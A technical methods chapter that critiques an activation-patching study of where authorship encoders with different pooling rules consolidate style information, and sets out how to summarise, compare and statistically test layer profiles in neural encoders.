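If a partial patch lost a tenth of its remaining effect at each later layer, a scorer that reads layer 22 would receive 28% of the effect of a patch at layer 10 and 53% of the effect of a patch at layer 16. A scorer that reads layer 13 would receive 73% of the effect of the patch at layer 10. Recovery would therefore rise earlier for the scorer that reads layer 13, even though the encoder is the same. This could explain some or all of the six-layer gap.

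We can test this without any training. Kulumba's *Deep-Stylometry* lists four released models: plain mean pooling, layerwise averaging, MaxSim and one patch per word. Running the same patching code on the plain mean-pooling model would remove the confound. If its consolidation layer is also near 10, the mixture probably isn't responsible for the early rise. If it is closer to 16, most of the gap comes from the mixture. Checking the learned weights in the layerwise model would also help, because a model that puts nearly all its weight on the last layer is close to plain mean pooling. The list doesn't include the two-token model, so repeating that curve would require retraining.

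### Is 0.5 the right baseline?

Kulumba and colleagues describe a rank recovery of 0.5 as chance. The natural way to count a recovery is to check whether the patched passage scores higher than the original negative did. Under this rule, a patch with no effect produces a tie, which counts as 0 if the score must be strictly higher and as 1 if equality is enough. The expected value is 0.5 only if the patch is equally likely to raise or lower the score.

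In the following example, the positive scores 0.80 and the negative scores 0.60. The last column applies a stricter rule, which requires the patch to restore more than half of the difference.

| Patched score | Share of the difference restored | Beats the negative's 0.60 | Beats the midpoint, 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.590 | −5% | No | No |
| 0.600 | 0% | Tie | No |
| 0.601 | 0.5% | Yes | No |
| 0.710 | 55% | Yes | Yes |

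If the study counts any increase, a recovery of 0.75 means that the score rose, however slightly, in three quarters of the triplets. The averaging model could then reach its consolidation layer while the patched passages still scored almost exactly like the negatives, although most readers would expect the authorship signal to have come together at that layer.

The dips below 0.5 suggest that patching doesn't move scores at random either. Over layers 3 to 12, copying vectors from the right author's passage worsens the MaxSim score more often than it improves it. Kulumba and colleagues' explanation is that corrupting these layers misleads the token matching. But the patch inserts clean vectors, so the corruption would have to come from the vectors it leaves in place. Mixing two passages may disrupt the later layers and lower the score regardless of who wrote the inserted text.

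The researchers could measure this damage with a control patch. They would copy vectors from a passage by an author who wrote neither the anchor nor the negative, and count how often the score rises. If it rose in 35% of triplets at layer 8, the right baseline for that layer would be 0.35, and a recovery of 0.35 with the positive's vectors would show no sign of authorship. A recovery of 0.5, which the current analysis would count as chance, would be evidence of a signal.

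Each model needs its own control, because their dips differ in depth. If patching damages MaxSim scores more, the MaxSim curve must rise further to reach 0.75, and it might do so at a later layer even if authorship information becomes usable at the same layer in both models.

### Score changes on different scales

Kulumba and colleagues also measured score sensitivity, the average size of the score change that a patch causes:

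$$\text{sensitivity}^{(\ell)} = \text{mean}\,\big|\,s_{\text{patched}}^{(\ell)} - s_{\text{corrupt}}\,\big|$$

The changes were largest for MaxSim, 10 to 20% smaller for two-token patches, and about ten times smaller for the averaging model. The researchers see this as independent support for two regimes. In their account, averaging compresses the tokens so heavily that restoring a layer makes little difference, while MaxSim can respond to changes in which tokens match.

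But these scores have different units, since the averaging model outputs a single cosine and the other two add up many. Dividing by the number of terms reverses the order, if the study used the same summed scores as in training:

| Scorer | Reported change, relative to MaxSim | Terms in the score | Change per term, relative to MaxSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSim | 1 | 130 | 1 |
| Two-token patches | 0.8 to 0.9 | 65 | 1.6 to 1.8 |
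| Averaging | About 0.1 | 1 | About 13 |

This doesn't show that averaging is the more sensitive scorer, since a change of 0.01 in a cosine may matter much more in one model than in another. A fairer measure would divide each model's average change by its own average difference between clean and corrupt scores. That would show how far a patch moves a passage from the negative's score towards the positive's.

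Sensitivity also ignores the direction of the change. A patch that lowers the score by 5 counts the same as one that raises it by 5, so high sensitivity in layers where rank recovery is below 0.5 may come largely from patches that make the score worse.

### Layer numbers and ModernBERT's attention

If the patching study's 23 layers are the embeddings plus ModernBERT-base's 22 transformer layers, layer 10 on the curve is the output of the tenth transformer layer.

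With this numbering, every token can attend to every other in layers 1, 4, 7, 10, 13, 16, 19 and 22, assuming that the base model follows the same pattern as the large one. The averaging model consolidates at layer 10 and reaches nearly full recovery at layer 13, and the MaxSim model consolidates at layer 16. All three are full-attention layers. These layers might matter even in a 130-token passage because, if the 128-token window is centred on each token, a token at the start of the passage can attend to only about half of it in the other layers.

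This could easily be a coincidence. The two-token model consolidates at layer 15, which isn't a full-attention layer, and the biggest jumps in Laya, the question-answering encoder, came at local layers. All three authorship models also have the same attention pattern, so the pattern can't create a gap between them by itself, but it could widen a small one if recovery tends to rise in steps at every third layer.

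Testing an encoder without this attention pattern would help settle the question. Kulumba and colleagues suggest RoBERTa, which uses full attention in every layer. They expect the exact layers to change and the gap to remain, but consider a second encoder secondary to their main question. However, their claim is about scorers in general, so a gap that appeared only in ModernBERT would count against it.

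Existing results on other encoders don't fill this gap. Kulumba and colleagues changed the scorer on E5, but they measured only search performance, not which layers concentrate the information. Alshomary and colleagues trained a different authorship encoder with a separate loss at every layer, which encourages each layer to represent authorship. Their results therefore can't show where an encoder concentrates authorship information when it is trained only on the final score.

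### How the curves change during training

Kulumba and colleagues repeated the patching at eight checkpoints, using only tier A triplets. Rank recovery is a yes-or-no measure and too coarse to follow a weak signal, so they switched to percentage recovery, the share of the score difference that a patch restores.

| Training step | Averaging model | MaxSim model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Recovery mostly in the top layers | – |
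| 1,500 | – | Spike at layers 5 to 10 |
| 3,000 | Curve rises at about layer 15 | – |
| 5,000 | – | Recovery mostly at layer 19 and above |
| 10,000 | Curve rises at about layer 13 | – |
| Final | Curve rises at about layer 9 | Rank recovery crosses 0.5 at about layer 15 |

In the researchers' account, training the averaging model first refines the layers nearest the scorer and then gradually reshapes the lower ones. The MaxSim model starts by matching identical words, a shortcut that gives it an easy signal from the lower layers. As training emphasizes hard negatives more, word matching is no longer enough and the model relies on higher layers, which use more context.

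The two-token model has no early spike. Its recovery emerges gradually in the upper layers, with a hump at layers 10 to 15 in the final checkpoint. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that averaging within pairs blurs the exact word matches, and that the hump may reflect how the gradient passes through both the pair and the maximum. The hump makes this model look less like the MaxSim model than it does in the rank recovery curves.

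The early MaxSim spike needs confirmation, because percentage recovery is unstable when the clean and corrupt scores are close, as the researchers acknowledge. If the positive scores 0.61, the negative 0.60 and the patched passage 0.65, recovery is 500%. One such triplet can outweigh many ordinary ones in an average. Scores this close are especially likely early in training, when the model has barely learned to separate authors.

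Recovery can also have the wrong sign. Suppose the final model ranks a triplet correctly, but at step 1,500 the positive scores 0.59 and the negative 0.60. A patch that lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.55 then counts as 500% recovery, because the change in score and the positive's score minus the negative's are both negative. Filtering the triplets again at every checkpoint would prevent this, and plotting the median would limit the effect of extreme values. If the spike remained, the researchers could test their explanation, word matching, by splitting the triplets according to how many words the anchor and positive share. The spike should be larger where they share more.

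Changes in the averaging model's layer weights could also explain the downward movement of its curve. If training shifts weight from the upper layers to the middle ones, partial patches in the middle layers affect the score more directly, and the curve can move down even if the encoder hardly changes. Recording the weights at each checkpoint would show whether they shift as the curve moves.

The two models may also have changed during training in more similar ways than it seems. After its early spike, the MaxSim model had most of its recovery at layer 19 and above by step 5,000, but its final curve crosses 0.5 at about layer 15. Its signal may therefore also have moved to lower layers later in training, though this is uncertain because the two measures differ. The averaging model's curve moved down by about four layers after step 10,000, and nothing indicates that it had settled when training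 stopped after one pass through the data. The six-layer gap could therefore partly reflect how quickly each model learns, and only longer training would show whether it lasts.

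## Comparing layer profiles and testing an inflection

The six-layer gap between the authorship encoders is the difference between the first layers at which their rank recovery exceeds 0.75. Other summaries of a layer profile can give a different gap or reverse the order of the encoders. A sharp rise can also come from the metric or from a few unusual authors, so it needs testing before anyone attributes it to the encoder.

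### One profile, several answers

Suppose that a probe for a yes-or-no property gives this profile in an eight-layer encoder, where guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 62 | 68 | 71 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 80 | 78 |

Write $a_\ell$ for the accuracy at layer $\ell$. The usual summaries put the property anywhere from layer 1 to layer 7:

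| Summary | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer | $\arg\max_\ell a_\ell$ | 7 |
| Earliest layer within 1 point of the best | $\min\{\ell : a_\ell \ge \max_k a_k - 1\}$ | 5 |
| Threshold crossing, at 75% | $\min\{\ell : a_\ell > 75\}$ | 4 |
| Centre of gravity | $\sum_\ell \ell\,(a_\ell-50)\,/\,\sum_\ell (a_\ell-50)$ | 5.0 |
| Layer with the largest gain | $\arg\max_\ell\,(a_\ell-a_{\ell-1})$ | 1 |

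The best layer is unreliable when the profile is flat near its peak. Here, if layer 5 scored one point higher and layer 7 one point lower, the best layer would move from 7 to 5.

Allowing a tolerance fixes that problem, but the result then depends on the size of the tolerance, and a profile with almost no signal will meet it at an early layer. In *Reading Between the Layers*, text generators answering multiple-choice questions had their best layer in the first third of the model only 45.8% of the time, yet an early layer always came within a point of the best. The useful information may form early, or these small models may barely beat guessing at any layer, which would put every layer close to the best.

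A threshold crossing does not measure the shape of the curve on either side of the threshold. It also penalises a model with a lower peak accuracy. If every accuracy above were 5 points lower, the peak would be exactly 75% and the curve would no longer cross the threshold at layer 4 or any other layer, even though the increases from layer to layer would be unchanged.

The centre of gravity uses the whole curve, but a flat profile puts it in the middle of the model. A profile with equal peaks at layers 2 and 8 puts it at layer 5, where there may be no peak. Researchers can also weight layers by their gains instead of their accuracy. If they count only increases, the example's centre moves from layer 5.0 to layer 2.5, so a reported centre of gravity means little unless the weights are known.

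To compare encoders with different numbers of layers, researchers often divide the layer number, $\ell$, by the number of the last layer, $L$. Layer 6 of 12 and layer 20 of 40 then have the same relative depth, $\ell/L = 0.5$, but they aren't necessarily equivalent. One layer is about 8% of the first model's depth and 2.5% of the second's, and either model may distribute its computation unevenly across layers.

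### Where accuracy peaks and where it rises

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that a property belongs where the model gains the most information about it, which may be well below the best layer. They use two measures of gain:

$$\text{gain}_\ell = \text{Acc}(\ell)-\text{Acc}(\ell-1), \qquad \text{conditional gain}_\ell = \text{Acc}([\ell;\ell-1])-\text{Acc}(\ell-1)$$

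The brackets mean that the probe reads both layers' vectors, joined end to end. The conditional version matters when a layer adds some information and loses other information. In the example above, layer 6 has a gain of zero, but it might have added 5 points' worth of new information and lost 5 points' worth of old. A probe that reads layers 5 and 6 together could detect the addition.

To compare tasks with different overall accuracy, they convert conditional gains to shares and count losses as zero:

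$$\text{share}_\ell = \frac{\max(0,\text{conditional gain}_\ell)}{\sum_{k=1}^{L}\max(0,\text{conditional gain}_k)}$$

The experiments used seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a different language. One pair of tasks was to predict a word's part of speech when it is the usual one for that word and when it isn't (such as "run" as a noun). The other pair was to find a word's parent (the word it depends on grammatically) and that parent's own parent. The table gives averages over the seven models.

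| Task | Best layer | Layer with the largest gain | Share of gains in layers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual part of speech | 3.6 | 2.3 | 76% |
| Unusual part of speech | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.1 | 61% |

For parts of speech, whether usual or unusual tags come first depends on how we summarize the accuracy curves. Accuracy on unusual tags peaks two and a half layers later than accuracy on usual ones, as we might expect if unusual tags need more context, but its largest gain comes a layer earlier than the largest gain for usual tags. Both results can be true of the same curves because accuracy on unusual tags rises sharply as soon as the first layer provides some context, then keeps rising slowly.

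The models differ a lot. The first layer supplied 44% of the gains for usual tags in the Finnish model and none in the German and Turkish models. Kunz and Kuhlmann don't attribute this to the languages, because the models also differ in training data and other details. Still, the variation is a good reason not to generalize from one encoder's profile.

A gain is usually less certain than the accuracy at one layer, because it is the difference between two noisy measurements. Kunz and Kuhlmann also warn that their measures suit information that accumulates steadily, and would mean less if it rose and fell repeatedly across layers. Their probes read single words, but a probe on a whole text needs a pooling rule, which directly affects the first gain. Mean pooling is already ahead of CLS at layer 0, as we saw earlier, so layer 1 has less to gain under mean pooling, even in the same encoder.

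### When the readout decides whether models converge

All the summaries so far need a property to predict. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers without one, by testing whether they arrange the same inputs in a similar way. Each row of the matrices $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$ is one input's vector, from the first and second layer respectively. After subtracting each column's mean,

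$$\text{CKA}(\mathbf{X},\mathbf{Y}) = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{Y}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{X}\rVert_F\,\lVert\mathbf{Y}^{\top}\mathbf{Y}\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1. Rotating or rescaling either set of vectors doesn't change it, so it can compare layers from different models, even if their vectors have different lengths.

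CKA still needs one vector per input, and the pooling rule can determine the conclusion. In *MOSAIC*, Chanda and Madiraju (2026) compared five image encoders on 512 small tiles from four microscope slides of tissue. For each layer of one encoder, they found the most similar layer of another, then compared these similarities near the start and end of the first encoder.

The average similarity across all ten pairs of encoders rose from 0.626 to 0.680 with the CLS vector and fell from 0.899 to 0.867 with mean pooling. Chanda and Madiraju count a pair as diverging if its similarity drops below 0.5 and stays there until the last layer. By that rule, four pairs diverged with CLS and none with mean pooling.

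All four of those pairs include CTransPath, an encoder that has no CLS token. The researchers used its first token instead, and they caution that this isn't a true CLS profile. So the four divergences tell us little about the models. The three encoders that do have CLS tokens give a cleaner comparison:

| Pair | CLS, early to late | Mean, early to late |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-H and Prov-GigaPath | 0.816 to 0.932 | 0.850 to 0.817 |
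| UNI2-H and CONCH | 0.836 to 0.946 | 0.967 to 0.866 |
| CONCH and Prov-GigaPath | 0.809 to 0.956 | 0.840 to 0.800 |

All three pairs converge with depth under CLS and diverge under mean pooling. Both columns use the same models and images, so the readout alone determines whether the pairs converge or diverge. Chanda and Madiraju also conclude that apparent convergence depends on how one summarises the tokens.

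The readout also changes how much each model seems to transform its input. In Prov-GigaPath, the similarity between the first and last layers was 0.168 with CLS and 0.780 with mean pooling.

One reason to interpret high CKA values with care is that the directions with the most variance dominate the score. Suppose two layers share one direction with a variance of 100, and each also has ten directions of its own with a variance of 1. With many inputs, their CKA is about $100^2/(100^2+10) = 0.999$, even though ten of the eleven directions in each layer are unrelated to those in the other. If the large direction encoded topic and the other ten encoded author style, CKA would stay high despite a complete change in how the layers represent style. In the tissue images, staining differences between the four slides could dominate the score in the same way, especially after averaging.

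The other reason is that the formula gives high scores to unrelated vectors when there are few inputs. For $n$ inputs and random vectors of $d_1$ and $d_2$ numbers, spread equally in all directions, the expected score is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_1 d_2}{(n+d_1)(n+d_2)}}$$

With 512 inputs and vectors of 1,536 numbers, the length that UNI2-H and Prov-GigaPath produce, the CKA floor is 0.75. Real vectors vary mainly in far fewer directions, so their floor is lower, but it could easily differ between CLS and mean vectors. Shuffling one model's inputs and recomputing CKA would measure the floor, and without that check a fixed cut-off of 0.5 means little.

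### How a pass-or-fail metric creates a sharp rise

A steep S-shaped curve can come from information that grows at a perfectly steady rate. Suppose that a patch restores the right ranking whenever some score margin is positive. The average margin starts at −1 and grows by 0.2 per layer, and individual triplets vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.2. The share of triplets that pass at layer $\ell$ is

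$$P_\ell = \Phi\left(\frac{-1+0.2\,\ell}{0.2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives this share, along with two variations on the example.

| Layer | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start −1, spread 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Start −2, spread 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
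| Start −1, spread 1 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

In the first row, the share goes from 0.02 to 0.98 in four layers only because a straight line crosses zero there.

Starting the margin at −2 shifts the whole rise in pass rate five layers up. Both models gather information at the same rate from the first layer on, so a plot of the average margin would show two parallel lines. A researcher who saw only the pass rates might conclude that the second model gathers its information later.

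The third row has the same average margin as the first at every layer, but the margins vary more across triplets. As a result, its share exceeds 0.75 at layer 9 instead of layer 6, although both rows reach 0.50 at layer 5.

In general, if the margin starts at $c$, grows by $b$ per layer and has a spread of $\sigma$, the share reaches 0.75 at

$$\ell = \frac{0.67\,\sigma - c}{b}$$

So a later crossing can mean slower growth, a lower start or more variation between triplets. Even the full pass-or-fail curve can't separate these explanations, because doubling $c$, $b$ and $\sigma$ together leaves every share unchanged. Rank recovery in the authorship study is a measure of this kind, so its six-layer gap doesn't by itself show that the two encoders gather information at different depths.

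Averaging can also hide sharp changes. If five triplets switch abruptly from 0 to 1, one each at layers 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, their average rises gradually from layer 4 to layer 12. Plotting some individual triplets as well as the average would show these jumps.

### Choosing a softer metric

Heimersheim and Nanda show the problem in a real model. They patched GPT-2 medium, a text generator, as it completed a sentence about which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and plotted several metrics from the same runs. The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15 and barely changed at other layers. The answer's probability jumped around layer 17, where the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers, rose only modestly.

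They call metrics like probability "overly sharp". Probability depends exponentially on the raw scores, so adding 2 to a score can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Discrete metrics such as rank and accuracy can also mislead, because they can give no credit to a component that contributes a lot without crossing the threshold, and all the credit to the one that happens to push the total across.

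Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using several metrics, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits. They trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, but it can give false positives. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high logit, and a patch that only damages the model can lower it, which improves the difference without restoring anything. Checking the two answers' logits separately reveals this. They consider discrete metrics suitable for confirming a finished hypothesis, when the aim is to test whether the model gets the answer right.

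For authorship encoders, a natural continuous measure is the average change in score after patching, divided by the average difference between the clean and corrupt scores:

$$R_\ell = \frac{\text{mean}_t\left(s^{(\ell)}_{t,\text{patched}}-s_{t,\text{corrupt}}\right)}{\text{mean}_t\left(s_{t,\text{clean}}-s_{t,\text{corrupt}}\right)}$$

The averages run over triplets $t$. Dividing by an average, rather than by each triplet's own difference, avoids the instability of percentage recovery. If $R_\ell$ also rises sharply at layer 10 or 16, the pass-or-fail rule didn't cause the rise.

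A soft metric can't remove sharpness that the intervention itself creates. Zhang and Nanda got a much higher peak in GPT-2 XL from random noise than from swapped words, whichever metric they used. Patching several neighbouring layers together also gave more pronounced peaks than patching them one at a time and adding the effects.

### How certain is a crossing?

Recovery rates measured on small samples are uncertain. For a rate $r$ measured on $n$ independent triplets, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. At a recovery rate of 0.75, the margin is 13 percentage points with 45 triplets and 16 with 28, the smallest number left in tier B of the authorship study. It would be 7 points with all 148 triplets.

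Those 148 triplets aren't independent, because they come from only ten author-sets. If an author has an unusual style, all of that author's triplets may be easy. A standard correction multiplies the margin of error by $\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}$, where $k$ is the number of triplets per author-set and $\rho$ is the correlation between triplets in the same author-set. With about 15 triplets per author-set and a modest correlation of 0.1, the margin grows from 7 points to 11.

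To convert the margin into an approximate number of layers, divide it by the slope of the curve. A margin of 16 points corresponds to about 1.6 layers where recovery rises by 10 points per layer, and to about 8 layers where it rises by 2 points per layer.

A bootstrap gives a more direct answer. It estimates how much a result might vary by recalculating it on many random resamples of the data. To find the uncertainty in the gap between two models:

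1. Draw ten author-sets at random from the original ten, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take every triplet from each author-set drawn, counting it as often as its author-set appears.
3. Recompute both models' recovery curves on these same triplets.
4. Record each model's crossing layer and the difference between them.
5. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval for the gap.

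To illustrate the effect, the table gives recovery in one model for three authors with the same number of triplets.

| Author | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

The average first exceeds 0.75 at layer 10. Drawing three authors in order, with replacement, has 27 equally likely outcomes. The crossing falls at layer 9 in four of them, layer 10 in thirteen, layer 11 in nine and layer 12 in one. For example, drawing A, A and B gives layer 9, and drawing B, C and C gives layer 11.

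Suppose a second model has the same curves, shifted up by six layers. Its crossing varies from layer 15 to layer 18, but in every draw it comes exactly six layers after the first model's. Using the same authors for both models in step 3 preserves this constant gap, while separate resamples would make the gap look much less certain than it is. If some authors' curves cross early in one model and late in the other, separate resamples can instead make the gap look more certain than it is.

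Defining the crossing as the first layer above 0.75 biases the result towards low layers, since each extra layer is another chance for noise to push the curve over the threshold. Requiring the curve to stay above the threshold for two or three layers reduces the bias. A resample in which the curve never crosses should count as "later than the last layer", because discarding it would remove the latest results.

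Ten author-sets are also few for a bootstrap, so the intervals will tend to be too narrow. Resampling by the anchor's author also ignores the links between triplets whose negatives share an author.

The same problem can arise in much larger studies. *Reading Between the Layers* reports a 95% interval of 0.85 to 1.54 points for the gain from its layer selector, based on 383 evaluation groups that come from only 12 encoders and eight datasets. Resampling whole encoders or datasets would probably widen the interval.

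Measuring how much the crossing varies between training runs requires retraining, because resampling texts doesn't capture that variation. With three runs per scorer and a standard deviation of two layers between runs, the 95% margin on the gap is about 4.5 layers, so a six-layer gap would exceed it. If the standard deviation were three layers, the margin would be about 6.8 layers and the same gap could be due to chance.

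### Matching the causal check to the claim

A rise in a probe's accuracy at a layer is much more convincing if an intervention also identifies that layer as important. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides an example in text generators that alternate full-attention layers with layers that need less computation. Some of these lighter layers use only nearby tokens, and others compress the earlier text into a running summary. The researchers hid a piece of information in a long text and trained a probe at each layer to identify it from the last token. Nearly all the gains in probe accuracy came at full-attention layers in the middle of the model.

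A second experiment limited how far back each kind of layer could reach, to about 2,048 tokens. Limiting the full-attention layers made the models much worse at predicting long documents, while limiting the layers that use less compute barely mattered. Both experiments suggest that the full-attention layers carry distant information. However, the second experiment limited all of these layers at once, so it doesn't confirm that the middle ones matter most.

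The layers where an intervention works best and those where a readout succeeds can also be separated by most of the model's depth. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, in six text generators. For each task, Nadaf computed the average difference between the model's hidden states with and without worked examples, then added this vector to the hidden state for a new question. This worked best at layers 2 to 8. But with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to intermediate hidden states, the right answer became readable only at layers 28 to 32.

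The two results are compatible. The added vector probably specifies the task, while the logit lens detects the finished answer, and the task has to be specified before the model can produce the answer. The result also depends on the decoder. In ten cases, the added vector worked but the logit lens didn't find the answer at any layer. A small neural network trained as a probe could read the answer in five of them. So an intervention tests a layer profile only if both target the same information, and a readout may fail just because it is too simple.

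### A protocol for testing a rise

A study that claims that one pooling rule moves a signal to a different layer could use these steps:

1. **Match the readouts.** Apply every readout to every encoder, with the same tokens, texts and layer numbering, and don't compare a single layer with a mixture of layers. This rules out a gap that comes from the measurement instead of the training.
2. **Choose several summaries in advance.** Publish the full curves with the best layer, the earliest layer near the best, the crossing and the gains. If they all give the same order, the result doesn't depend on a convenient choice of summary.
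3. **Plot a continuous margin.** A rise that appears only in the pass rate may be a steady change crossing a threshold.
4. **Run the controls.** For probes, random labels and an untrained encoder rule out memorisation and simple word identities. For patching, copying vectors from an unrelated author rules out mere disruption, and a complete patch between texts of equal length rules out errors in the code.
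5. **Resample by author.** Compute the interval for the difference between the two crossings, using the same authors for both models. This guards against a gap that depends on a few unusual writers.
6. **Retrain with several seeds and a second encoder.** Seeds show whether the gap is larger than the variation between training runs. An encoder with a different attention pattern tests whether the gap is peculiar to one architecture.
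7. **Intervene around the rise.** Patch in both directions, and block attention in the layers just before and after the rise. This separates information that the score depends on from information that is merely present. The intervention should target the same property as the profile, and the prediction should come first, for example that blocking layers 8 to 10 will hurt the averaging model much more than the MaxSim model.
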